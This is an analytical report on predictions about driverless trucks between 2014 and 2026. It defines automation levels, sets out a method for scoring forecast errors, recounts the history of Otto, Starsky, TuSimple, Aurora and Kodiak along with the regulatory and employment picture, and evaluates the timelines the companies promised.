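# Did Industry Insiders or Outside Commentators Better Predict Driverless Trucks?

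## What exactly was being forecast, and how can the forecasts be scored?

A driverless truck is a heavy truck that drives itself on public roads with nobody on board responsible for the driving. The idea drew a great deal of money and attention in the mid-2010s because trucking is a very large business that spends heavily on drivers. In the United States, trucks carried about 70% of freight in 2016, and nearly 1.9 million people drove heavy trucks for a living, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Automated Trucking* (2019). Drivers' pay made up about a third of a trucking company's operating costs.

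Between 2014 and 2020, start-ups, truck makers, trade journalists, consultants, academics and newspapers predicted when driverless trucks would arrive. By December 2026, driverless trucks were hauling freight for paying customers in the southern United States, but only on a small scale. Some of the forecasters had inside knowledge of the technology or the trucking business, and others did not. Their forecasts have to be compared carefully because they often used the same words for different events.

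### What makes a truck driverless

Engineers grade driving automation on a six-step scale, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the system can drive anywhere, in any conditions). Level 4 is the relevant level for trucks. According to GAO, a Level 4 system handles all of the driving in certain conditions, such as highways in good weather, and no human has to take over while those conditions hold. At Level 3, a person must stay alert throughout.

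The conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a system has approval. Engineers call these the "operational design domain", which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, explains as the times and places a feature is meant to work in. Level 4 includes both a truck that can manage one Texas interstate in dry daylight and a truck that can manage every American highway in the rain. A forecast of "Level 4 trucks by 2020" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the conditions.

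The grade also does not specify who is in the cab. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the scale, defines the levels by the roles that the design gives to the person and the system, regardless of what either does on a particular day. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. People who ride in automated trucks also differ by role. A safety driver sits in the driving seat and must take over if the system fails, so a truck with a safety driver is not driverless, even if its system is built to Level 4. An observer rides along with no duty to drive.

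In practice, it can be hard to decide whether a service counts as driverless. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving systems, began a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Less than three weeks later, the company put a person back in the driver's seat, as Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported. PACCAR, which manufactures the trucks, had asked for this because they contained some prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the system remained responsible for everything, including pulling over. Yet Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) described a person who could intervene if needed. Both accounts can be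 true, since someone may be able to grab the wheel without having any duty to do so. The service stayed driverless if judged by the observer's role, but a stricter judge who wants an empty seat would wait until 2026. That year, Aurora unveiled trucks that need no human in the cab, though a roadside mechanic may sometimes ride in the back, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

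### Why the highway came first

Hardly any developer planned to remove people from the whole journey. None of the five technology developers GAO interviewed was working on a truck that would drive itself from door to door in all conditions. Most of them planned some version of hub-to-hub trucking, in which the truck drives itself on the highway between depots and people drive the local stretches at either end.

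The fullest description comes from *Driverless?* (2018), a report by Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He called the depots "autonomous truck ports" and placed them on the edges of cities, beside interstate exits. A local driver brings a trailer from the warehouse to the port, and a self-driving tractor hauls it to another port, where a second local driver picks it up and delivers it. In the Penn Today interview *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*, Viscelli gave the example of a truck that runs from the outskirts of Philadelphia to the outskirts of Chicago. The report compared this plan with five others. Two involved platoons, in which trucks follow closely behind a leader, with a person either in every truck or only in the first. The other three used remote operators who steer on local streets, a driver who sleeps in the back while the truck covers the highway,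 and trucks that go straight from one warehouse to another near the interstate. Viscelli judged the hub-to-hub version most likely to spread.

The number of jobs forecast to be at risk depends on which plan is assumed. News stories at the time often said that all of the roughly 2.1 million American heavy-truck drivers were at risk. Viscelli counted only long-distance jobs that consist mostly of highway driving and involve few other tasks, which gave 294,000, or about one in seven.

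Paxton (2026) writes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that an autonomous truck's task is mostly driving down a highway along a known route, which sounds straightforward to automate. Highways have few pedestrians or cyclists, and all the traffic on one side of the road goes the same way. Several of the people GAO interviewed expected automated trucks to need such simpler surroundings at first.

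Speed and weight, however, make highway trucks harder to automate. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A truck that slows by 4 metres per second every second needs about 22 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and about 105 metres from 65. At the higher speed, each second of delay before braking adds another 29 metres. The usual federal limit for a loaded truck on the interstates is 80,000 pounds, about twenty times the weight of a car, so at the same speed its brakes must absorb about twenty times the energy. The system must therefore recognise a stopped car or a lost tyre from very far away. A developer, a manufacturer and a researcher told GAO that lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with lasers, might be less useful at high speed because of its limited range. Aurora's 2026 trucks have sensors that reach up to a kilometre.

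With no one in the cab, someone or something else has to deal with a burst tyre, answer a roadside inspector, and bring forty tons to a safe stop if the main computer fails. City robotaxis also have to stop safely after a fault, but from much lower speeds and with far less mass.

### Five events behind one phrase

"Self-driving trucks by 2020" could refer to at least five different events, ranging from a single trip to a change in the labour market. Years or decades may separate one from the next.

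| Event | What has to happen | Was "by 2020" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised demonstration | A truck drives itself on a public road while a person on board stands ready to take over | Yes |
| First empty-cab run on a public highway | A truck completes a trip in ordinary traffic with nobody on board | Arguable |
| Regular paid driverless service | Customers pay for routine loads, and nobody on board has a duty to drive | No, about five years too early |
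| Fleets of thousands | Carriers run thousands of driverless trucks | No, and still missing in December 2026 |
| Visible loss of driving jobs | Automation reduces the number of drivers enough to show in employment figures | No, and still missing in December 2026 |

The supervised demonstration came early, in October 2016, when a truck from the start-up Otto hauled a load of Budweiser 120 miles through Colorado while its driver rode in the sleeper berth. The first empty-cab run is harder to date. Viscelli records that Starsky Robotics, another start-up, announced a trip on public roads with nobody in the vehicle in March 2018, but a scorer still has to decide how long such a run must be and whether the road must be open to other traffic.

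Fleets of thousands of driverless trucks were still some way off in 2026. In July Aurora was planning to have 200 by the end of the year, and Hirschbach Motor Lines, an Iowa carrier, had signed a memorandum to buy 500, with deliveries to start in 2027. Fleets this small could cause almost no job losses. Even if each of 200 trucks did the work of three drivers, they would replace 600 drivers, or about 0.03% of those GAO counted.

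Job losses from automation would also be hard to spot. Turnover at large truckload carriers ran at 94% a year in early 2018, so a carrier could shrink its workforce considerably just by hiring fewer replacements. A fall in driver numbers could also come from a slump in freight. The forecast event should therefore count only if the fall is large enough to see and there is some reason to attribute it to automation.

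The forecasts in GAO's interviews differ largely because they were about different events. Several interviewees, including technology developers, thought that trucks able to drive themselves for part of a route might be in commercial use within 5 to 10 years. Others, including two researchers, said that widespread deployment of the same trucks could take more than 10 years. Department of Transportation officials said that large carriers would need decades to replace their fleets with trucks that drive themselves for the whole route.

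Even the word "driverless" has no consistent meaning. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues review forecasts for passenger cars and reserve "self-driving" for highly automated vehicles with a safety driver and "driverless" for those without one. Journalists and executives rarely followed any such rule. When a forecast's wording fits more than one event, it is fairest to quote the wording and score the forecast against each event.

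### Insiders and outsiders

The forecasters fall into three groups. Technology insiders are the start-ups and the self-driving divisions of large technology companies that build driverless systems, along with their investors. Trucking insiders make, own or drive trucks, or report on them for the trade press. Outside commentators work in neither business and include academics, think tanks, banks and general newspapers.

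It makes sense to treat start-ups and truck makers as separate groups of insiders, because their interests and knowledge differ. A start-up knows what its software can do and needs investors to believe in it, while a truck maker is responsible for brakes and steering that may fail. The two sides still disagreed in the summer of 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that PACCAR's chief executive told investors the company was not yet planning to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, while Aurora, its partner, was going ahead with trucks from another manufacturer.

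Some forecasters fit none of the groups neatly, and they need a fixed rule:

- Consultancies count as outside commentators even when the industry pays them, because they neither build the systems nor haul the freight. The client still matters, and belongs next to the forecast wherever it is known.
- Professors who founded or joined a self-driving company count as technology insiders from that date. What they said before it counts as academic opinion.
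- A report that a research body wrote together with a trade association goes with the body that published it, with the partners named.
- Truck makers with their own self-driving divisions stay among the trucking insiders.

Counting industry-funded consultants as outsiders makes the outsiders look more like the industry, so any measured gap between the groups will tend to be too small.

One group may also repeat another's forecasts. Agrawal and colleagues read 633 articles and reports in full and found 100 that gave dates for automated cars, but most of those dates came from other sources. After tracing the citations back, they had 43 sources with forecasts of their own. In trucking, GAO's "5 to 10 years" appears in a government document but came in part from the companies developing the trucks, so it counts as the forecast of the people who gave it. Viscelli's study is harder to classify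 because it drew on interviews with engineers, venture capitalists, trucking firms and drivers. But the conclusions were the author's own and Viscelli worked for neither industry, so it counts as well-informed outside commentary.

### Measuring a miss

Three numbers describe how a dated forecast turned out. The horizon is the number of years between the forecast and the date it names. The slip is how many years after that date the event happened, and it is negative if the event came early. The stretch is the number of years between the forecast and the event, divided by the horizon.

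Suppose that somebody said in 2016 that paid driverless service would begin in 2020, and it began in 2025. The horizon is 4 years and the slip is 5. The forecaster expected to wait 4 years and the world waited 9, so the stretch is 9/4 = 2.25. The three are related by a simple formula:

stretch = 1 + slip / horizon

It helps to have both slip and stretch because a five-year error is much better on a fifteen-year forecast than on a four-year one. A forecaster who in 2005 named 2020 for the same service would also have a slip of 5 years, but a stretch of only 20/15, or about 1.33. An event that arrives early gives a negative slip and a stretch below 1.

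Stretch works poorly at short horizons. A 2016 forecast of 2017 for an event that happened in 2025 has a stretch of 9. A promise for the end of the current year has a horizon of zero, so its stretch can't be calculated and only its slip is useful. Agrawal and colleagues list two such promises, which Tesla made about its cars in 2019 and 2021.

Many forecasters gave a range. Agrawal and colleagues record the early end as the optimistic prediction and the late end as the conservative one, so GAO's "5 to 10 years" from 2019 becomes 2024 to 2029. For a service that began in 2025, the optimistic end has a slip of 1 year and a stretch of 1.2, and the conservative end has a slip of minus 4 years and a stretch of 0.6. The event fell inside the range, but a wide range is more likely to include the actual date, so a forecaster who allows for everything from next year to mid-century deserves little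 credit for being right.

The date of the event can also be disputed. If Aurora's 2025 service doesn't count because an observer sat in the driver's seat, and the right year is 2026, the 2016 forecast of 2020 has a slip of 6 years and a stretch of 2.5. This change is modest and shifts the scores of all forecasts of that event in the same direction.

A forecast is unresolved if its event has not yet happened. If somebody said in 2016 that thousands of driverless trucks would be on the road by 2020, the final slip is unknown, but by December 2026 it is at least 6 years and the stretch is at least 2.5. The comparison has to include these minimum figures because some of the worst misses concern events that still have not occurred, and dropping them would make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Other forecasts are unresolved because their date has not arrived. Viscelli wrote in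 2018 that any significant effect on jobs was unlikely within a decade, which looks sound so far but stays open until 2028.

None of these numbers measures calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If someone gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. Calibration can rarely be checked for driverless trucks because few people gave probabilities. Most said that trucks "could" or "may" arrive, or named a year. Viscelli called predictions of when the technology would be ready for wide adoption "guesstimates" at best. A year alone might be a forecaster's best guess, the earliest date they thought possible, or a target to show investors, and the wording seldom makes clear which.

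More probability forecasts would have been of limited help, because all the forecasts concern one technology in one period. The same delay made many of them wrong together, so a hundred missed dates for paid service are closer to one independent error than to a hundred. We can measure from the record how early or late each group's dates were, but we can seldom tell whether a forecaster was as confident as the evidence justified.

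## What actually happened to driverless trucks between 2014 and 2026?

### Supervised demonstrations came first and came early

In July 2014 the German truck maker Daimler drove a prototype along a stretch of autobahn near Magdeburg that was closed to other traffic. On 5 May 2015 its brand Freightliner presented the Inspiration Truck at the Hoover Dam, with a licence from Nevada to run on the state's public highways. The truck kept its lane, speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver still had to change lanes and be ready to take over, which made the truck a Level 3 vehicle.

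Otto's beer delivery of 20 October 2016 went further because the driver left the seat. The truck carried about 50,000 cans of Budweiser down Interstate 25 from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs. The driver drove on the streets and ramps at each end, and police cars escorted the truck on the highway.

Longer trips followed within three years. In early 2018 Embark, a San Francisco start-up, sent a truck about 2,400 miles from Los Angeles to Jacksonville, Florida. In December 2019 the California company Plus carried a load of butter 2,800 miles from California to Pennsylvania. Both trucks had safety drivers. By then several start-ups were also charging customers for supervised loads, so trucks that drove themselves on the highway with a paid driver aboard were already in ordinary commercial use.

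### The first empty cabs

Starsky Robotics has the earliest claim to a driverless truck run in ordinary traffic. Its 2018 run doesn't qualify because it covered seven miles of a Florida road with no other traffic. On 16 June 2019, the company ran a truck with nobody inside for 9.4 miles among other vehicles on Florida's Turnpike. The truck left a rest area, merged, changed lanes and held about 55 miles an hour. A remote operator could steer it when necessary. Starsky planned to run its business this way, with software driving on the highway and people at screens handling the difficult parts.

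TuSimple, a company with offices in San Diego and China, made a longer run on 22 December 2021. Its truck drove about 80 miles at night from a rail yard in Tucson, Arizona, to a distribution centre near Phoenix, on city streets as well as Interstate 10. Nobody was on board and nobody steered it remotely, but a scout vehicle drove ahead to look for problems, another company vehicle followed, and police cars trailed the convoy. TuSimple made a few more such runs in 2022 and then stopped.

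Either date is defensible. A strict judge could reject Starsky's run because it used a remote operator, or TuSimple's because it had escorts, though neither truck had a person on board. A forecast of 2020 was a year too late by Starsky's date and a year too early by TuSimple's.

### Paid service, and who sat in the cab

The first paid driverless freight on American public roads traveled in box trucks, which are much smaller than the 80,000-pound tractor-trailers that the forecasts were about. From August 2021, Gatik, a California start-up, carried groceries for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, with nobody at the wheel. Its trucks drove a fixed loop of about seven miles on a few local streets. If these trucks count, paid driverless service began in 2021.

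Kodiak, which Otto co-founder Don Burnette started in 2018, began hauling sand with nobody in the cab in the winter of 2024–25. Its customer was Atlas Energy Solutions, an oilfield supplier in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico. Heavy Duty Trucking's report on Kodiak's third-quarter 2025 results put the Atlas fleet at 10 driverless trucks. These full-size trucks do routine work for a paying customer, but they run mainly on private, unpaved lease roads at low speed, and a driverless truck as defined so far has to work on public roads. The service therefore shows that carriers will pay for trucks without drivers, but not when such trucks will haul highway freight.

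Aurora hauled its first driverless loads between Dallas and Houston in the last days of April 2025. It announced the service on 1 May, which is why some accounts give May as the start. By then the trucks had covered about 1,200 miles without a driver. The early customers were Uber Freight and Hirschbach. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, rode in the back of the cab on the first run.

From mid-May, Aurora's trucks carried an observer at PACCAR's request. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, Aurora switched trucks so that it could run without one. It bought LT tractors from International Motors, another American manufacturer, and planned to run them with nobody in the cab from the second quarter of 2026.

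Meanwhile, the service grew with observers aboard. Trucking Dive reported in the autumn of 2025 that Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles on public roads, with five trucks delivering freight regularly. Aurora had started driving at night in August and had also opened a route of roughly 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, at first westbound only because engineers were still validating the return trip. Longer routes matter commercially because federal rules limit a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break, so one person can't drive the roughly 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in one shift.

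By early 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles and were running on 10 routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, including at night and in rain and fog, according to Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*. Paxton puts the total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. Aurora thus averaged about 17,000 miles a month in its first six months and more than 40,000 a month after that.

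Driverless mileage grew quickly but was still tiny. A human-driven truck covers 100,000 to 125,000 miles a year, according to Yahoo Finance. At that rate, Aurora's driverless miles in its first 14 months equalled about one year of driving by four trucks. A person sat in the front seat for nearly all of those miles.

Aurora's second-generation trucks arrived in July 2026, a few weeks after the planned quarter had ended. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Roush, the engineering company fitting Aurora's equipment to the International tractors, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site, reported that the new hardware should cost less than half as much as the old and that commercial use began at the end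 of July. By the stricter test of an empty front seat, paid service therefore began 15 months later than by Aurora's own test.

Aurora's finances in mid-2026 were still those of a development project. CFi.CN reports second-quarter revenue of $2 million, double the figure from a year earlier, and a net loss of $270 million. Aurora kept its full-year revenue forecast of $14 million to $16 million, most of which would have to come after June.

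The company's target of 200 trucks by the end of December implied a much larger business, worth about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. CFi.CN gives Aurora's target price as more than $2 a mile when it supplies the truck, the insurance and the driving. At that price, each truck would have to cover close to 200,000 miles a year, well beyond what one driver can legally manage, so the plan depends on trucks that hardly ever stop. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Aurora already expected 2027 revenue to be 150% above the level of late 2026.

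Aurora had five trucks in regular driverless service in October 2025 and expected to have ten by that December. It planned to grow from ten to 200 within a single year, adding most of those trucks in the five months after the new model went into service.

### The other developers in late 2026

Kodiak came closest to joining Aurora in running driverless trucks on the highway. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported on 8 September that the company's safety case for long-haul driving was 93% complete. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough within its operating limits. Three weeks later, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that the company's trucks were completing the Interstate 45 run without the observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the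 end of the year. The observer was effectively a safety driver, so these runs count as supervised. On 1 December, Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) still described the highway debut as approaching.

Volvo builds trucks for other developers and sells transport through its subsidiary Volvo Autonomous Solutions. In May 2026, Aurora and Volvo Autonomous Solutions' *Volvo and Aurora Launch Autonomous Truck Route to Oklahoma City* (2026) announced a new route and deliveries directly to customers' sites. FleetOwner reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. "Autonomous" in such announcements can describe a truck with a safety driver, as in Volvo's earlier Texas freight runs, so neither launch by itself shows when driverless service began.

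In July 2025, Bot Auto, the Houston company of TuSimple co-founder Xiaodi Hou, ran a truck with nobody aboard on public roads between two yards in Houston. This was a third candidate for the list of empty-cab runs, but the first took place several years earlier.

Three better-known developers had no regular driverless freight service at the end of 2025:

- Waabi, of Toronto, had postponed its debut in Texas until a Volvo truck with backup brakes and steering was ready.
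- Torc, which belongs to Daimler Truck, was testing with safety drivers and aiming for 2027.
- Plus had turned to supplying software to truck makers, also with 2027 in view.

### Companies that left

Most of the companies in the early demonstrations were gone before paid service began. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects, and the main cases support that description.

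| Company | What it had done | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Otto | Beer delivery, 2016 | Uber bought it in August 2016 and closed the truck programme in July 2018 |
| Starsky Robotics | Empty-cab highway run, 2019 | Shut down in early 2020 |
| Embark | Coast-to-coast supervised run, 2018 | Sold in 2023 for about $71 million, after a stock market debut in 2021 that valued it at around $5 billion |
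| Waymo's truck programme | Supervised freight from 2018 | Waymo shelved it in July 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis |
| TuSimple | Empty-cab night run, 2021 | Announced the end of its US business in December 2023 and later turned to animation and video games |

Smaller firms also closed or were sold. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, bought the truck start-up Ike in 2020, and the platooning company Locomation closed in 2023. By 2021, two companies had run a truck with no one in it on a highway open to traffic. Both had left American trucking by the time Aurora began charging for driverless loads. For those companies, such a run was not a sign that paid service was near.

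Some of the people and technology moved to other companies. Burnette went from Otto to Kodiak and Hou from TuSimple to Bot Auto. Aurora took over what remained of Uber's self-driving division at the start of 2021.

### The rules

Driverless freight began in Texas partly because the state had allowed it for years. A 2017 law let vehicles operate without a human inside if they could obey traffic laws and had insurance and a recording device, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. Arizona was similarly open, which is why TuSimple ran there. In 2025, Texas passed a law requiring companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before running commercially without a driver. The requirement took effect in 2026, after Aurora's service had started.

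California, by contrast, let companies test self-driving cars from 2014 but barred self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so driverless trucks could run west from Texas only as far as Arizona. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, also wanted a law requiring a trained person in every self-driving truck. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both.

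California's ban on heavy driverless trucks ended in 2026. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive testing permits, in August (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Days earlier, the Teamsters had sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Companies need further permits to run a commercial driverless service in California, so nobody could yet haul paid driverless loads to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which are among the country's largest sources of truck freight.

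The most concrete federal dispute was over warning triangles. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to put out three warning devices, the farthest of them 200 feet back on a divided highway. Because a truck with nobody aboard can't do this, Waymo and Aurora asked in January 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused at the end of 2024, saying the companies had not shown that beacons would be as safe. Aurora sued the agency and launched its service while the case was pending. In October 2025 the agency granted a temporary waiver that allowed beacons, and Heavy Duty Trucking listed the waiver among Kodiak's developments that quarter.

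Congress never passed a law on driverless trucks, and the main self-driving bills of 2017 covered only vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less. That left heavy trucks to the states and to regulations written for human drivers.

### Fleets and driving jobs

At the end of 2026, fleets of thousands of driverless trucks were still only planned. The largest single commitment was Hirschbach's memorandum for 500 trucks. When Aurora (2026) announced it on 30 April, the final terms and timing still depended on binding agreements that the two companies hoped to complete later that year. CFi.CN reported that deliveries would run into 2028.

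By a rough calculation, the event could happen in the autumn of 2028. Aurora would pass 2,000 trucks then if it reached 200 in December 2026, Roush built 1,000 a year from January, and every truck went straight into service. This is optimistic because it assumes that the production line starts at full speed and never stops. Other developers could bring the date forward, but none of them had a highway fleet to build on. A factory-built alternative would take longer. Transport Topics reported in the summer of 2026 that Aurora and PACCAR were still defining how the third-generation hardware would fit into PACCAR's assembly lines.

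The number of heavy-truck drivers rose by about 27% between 2014 and 2024. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its yearly survey of employers, counted about 1.63 million heavy and tractor-trailer drivers in May 2014, 1.86 million in 2019, 1.80 million in the pandemic year of 2020 and 2.07 million in May 2024. The survey leaves out self-employed drivers, which is why its numbers are lower than GAO's. Median annual pay for drivers in the survey rose from about $39,500 to about $57,400 over the same ten years, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

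All those figures predate Aurora's launch, so they cannot show whether paid driverless service has affected jobs. They do rule out job losses on the scale that some commentators expected before 2024. Any effect since then must be very small, because so few driverless trucks are in service.

Other causes affect trucking employment far more than driverless trucks do. The freight market weakened after 2022, and about 30,000 people, many of them drivers, lost their jobs when Yellow, one of the country's largest carriers, collapsed in 2023.

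### The dates to score against

Where a reasonable judge could choose between two dates, the table gives both. The later date applies the stricter reading of the event.

| Event | Date | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised demonstration | May 2015 or October 2016 | Freightliner's Level 3 truck in Nevada; Otto's 120-mile delivery with the driver out of the seat | Resolved |
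| First empty-cab run on a public highway | June 2019 or December 2021 | Starsky's 9.4 miles in Florida with a remote operator; TuSimple's 80 miles in Arizona with escort vehicles | Resolved |
| Regular paid driverless service | April 2025 or July 2026 | Aurora between Dallas and Houston, with an observer from mid-May 2025; Aurora's second-generation trucks with no observer | Resolved |
| Fleets of thousands | None | Aurora's target was 200 trucks by the end of 2026 | Unresolved |
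| Visible loss of driving jobs | None | Employers reported 27% more heavy-truck drivers in 2024 than in 2014 | Unresolved |

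## What did the companies building driverless trucks promise?

The companies building driverless trucks often kept their promises to demonstrate the technology, but did much worse with promises of a commercial service. The dates they predicted from 2016 to 2019 for trucks working without drivers were mostly four to eight years too early, and several of the companies closed before anyone ran such a service. A few developers declined to name a date.

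### Lior Ron's two forecasts

Lior Ron and Anthony Levandowski, both formerly of Google, founded Otto with two colleagues in January 2016. They planned to sell a kit that would let an existing truck drive itself on the highway. Accounts of Otto often credit Ron with saying that its self-driving fleets would be on the road by early 2017. If he did, it was one of the worst predictions of the period.

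The claim goes back to Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google*, published on 19 August 2016, just after Uber bought Otto. In the reporter's paraphrase, Ron expected "to start deploying Otto's self-driving fleets by early next year". Otto was testing six trucks at the time. The Forward's *Meet Lior Ron, the Israeli Tech Guru* repeated the sentence and credited Fortune, so the two articles are effectively one source. Later accounts dropped the word "start", which made it seem that Ron expected the fleets to be operating by then.

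Judging by other statements from the same month, the fleets Ron mentioned on 19 August were most likely customers' trucks trying out the kit before it was in commercial use. Sage (2016), a Reuters reporter, wrote that Otto wanted owner-operators and larger partners to begin testing the kit by the end of the year, and that Levandowski had a target of "thousands" of testers by 2017. Otto had not announced when the kit would go on sale. Government Technology's *4 Ways Self Driving Trucks Could Improve Transportation* reported that Ron told a press event on 8 August that the work was "probably not even a five-year exercise" and that Otto could "start deploying the technology commercially in the next couple years".

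Otto also planned for one person to ride in each of its trucks and be free to nap, according to Business Insider's *Inside the cavernous warehouse*. A sleeping driver can't take over, so the finished product would have needed a Level 4 system, but a customer testing an early kit would have had to stay awake.

The score depends heavily on whether Ron meant supervised or driverless fleets. Uber announced in March 2018 that its trucks were hauling freight in Arizona with safety drivers, so supervised fleets arrived about a year later than he forecast. Driverless fleets arrived about eight years late, going by Aurora's launch in April 2025. The stretch for driverless fleets would be around 15, but that means little for a forecast that looked only about seven months ahead.

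Ron's statement of 8 August is a better test because it is in his own words. "The next couple years" from August 2016 means August 2018, which gives a slip of nearly 7 years and a stretch of 4.4. His outer limit of five years gives a slip of 3.7 years and a stretch of 1.7. Uber closed the truck programme in 2018 without coming close to Levandowski's target of thousands of testers.

Ron's other well-known forecast is much harder to fault. On 27 March 2017 he told a San Francisco conference that he expected driverless trucks to routinely drive on American freeways within the next decade, according to *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec* (Vanian, 2017). This is also a paraphrase of his words. The decade ends in March 2027.

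The forecast covered only freeways. Ron said that people would still have to steer trucks through cities, and that AI would be a "co-pilot" to drivers for the "foreseeable future". The word "routinely" could also mean either on one busy route or across the whole network. If regular paid service on some freeways is enough, the forecast came true two years early, with a stretch of 0.8. If the trucks have to be common across the country, they would need to spread far beyond the Southwest by March 2027, which will not happen. Even if that took until 2032, the error would be moderate, with a stretch of 1.5.

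Ron's timeline went from a few months in August 2016 to ten years in March 2017, but the two forecasts could be consistent if he expected a roll-out to start in 2017 and become routine by 2027. The later forecast has held up better, largely because it committed him to less.

### Demonstrations kept, services missed

Otto kept its promise of a demonstration. In an exchange reprinted by Safehaven, the magazine Backchannel asked Ron in 2016 when the first driverless truck would carry commercial cargo. He replied that Otto wanted to "demonstrate a cargo route in the foreseeable future". The beer delivery in Colorado followed that October.

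Starsky Robotics gave a more precise date. Its chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, said on 28 February 2017 that he expected to "remove human drivers from certain vehicles by the end of the year", according to Transport Topics' *Starsky Robotics Sees 'Last Mile' Solution for Driverless Trucks*. Overdrive's *New autonomous trucking tech startup looking at taking drivers out of trucks* (2017) reported the same plan that spring. It also reported that Starsky had made a 140-mile trip with a driver aboard, on which the system drove about 85% of the way, and had yet to test its remote driving heavily on the highway. Business Insider also reported a year-end target and said Seltz-Axmacher expected to beat Tesla to it.

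Starsky missed the deadline by about two months with its run on an empty road and by about a year and a half with its run in ordinary traffic in June 2019, and neither run was a service. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics sees truckers as essential to future of driverless trucking* reported that Starsky had three autonomous trucks that month and planned to have 25 driverless ones by 2020. WLRN's *Driverless Big Rigs Could Be Hitting Florida Highways Next Year* (2019) reported that Starsky wanted to hire 100 drivers so that enough of them could qualify to steer trucks remotely when it began removing drivers from the cabs in 2020. Starsky closed early that year, and Seltz-Axmacher told Park, an editor at Heavy Duty Trucking, that adopting the technology might be harder than people thought.

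TuSimple changed its dates more often than Starsky did:

- An early plan was for a commercial demonstration in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Driverless Trucks Are Revving Their Engines*.
- In September 2017, TuSimple hoped to open a commercial service in 2019 on the 120 miles of highway between Tucson and Phoenix, pending regulatory approval, as The Drive reported.
- That December, Chuck Price, then its vice president of product, said TuSimple could be "driver-out in the 2020 timeframe, at least in limited areas", if regulators were supportive. Price did not expect driverless trucks nationwide by then, according to Brandt (2017), in *How TuSimple is Becoming a Leader in Self-Driving Truck Technology*.
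- In October 2019, chief financial officer Cheng Lu said the company was "on track for a 'driver-out' demonstration in 2021", in Fleet Owner's *TuSimple plans freight deliveries without drivers in 2021* (2019).

TuSimple made the run on 22 December 2021, so Lu's forecast was right with nine days to spare. But TuSimple had changed the event along with the date, so the list doesn't show that its forecasting improved. In 2017 the company was talking about a commercial service, and by 2019 it was talking about a demonstration on one or two routes. Lu pointed out in the same interview that 20 states already allowed commercial operation without a driver, and said, "If you want to go driverless today you can do it," so TuSimple can't blame regulators for missing 2020.

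TuSimple's executives forecast a service in the same month that Lu forecast a demonstration. Price told Lockridge (2019), in *TuSimple Plans to Offer Fully Self-Driving Trucks Within 5 Years*, that the company would take orders after the demonstration and expected the first factory-built trucks in 2023. Instead, TuSimple announced at the end of 2023 that it was leaving the American market. The two forecasts turned out completely differently, though they came from the same management with the same inside knowledge. TechNode (2019) reported that the company also planned to run 1,500 cargo trucks by the end of 2021, though it isn't clear that all of them were to be driverless. Two months after that report, its North American fleet had 41 trucks.

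A demonstration is easier to forecast than a service because the company controls most of it. TuSimple could choose the road and the night, send other vehicles along with the truck, and shorten or simplify the run if the deadline was close. A service has to carry customers' loads on their schedule, with equipment that lasts. In *Clear lanes. Full tanks. Can’t wait!* (2019), Kodiak AI warned against pursuing a perfect demonstration at the expense of a production vehicle. Trucks are built to last a million miles, Kodiak wrote, and the self-driving equipment has to last as long. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora's hardware designed for a million miles did not reach customers until July 2026.

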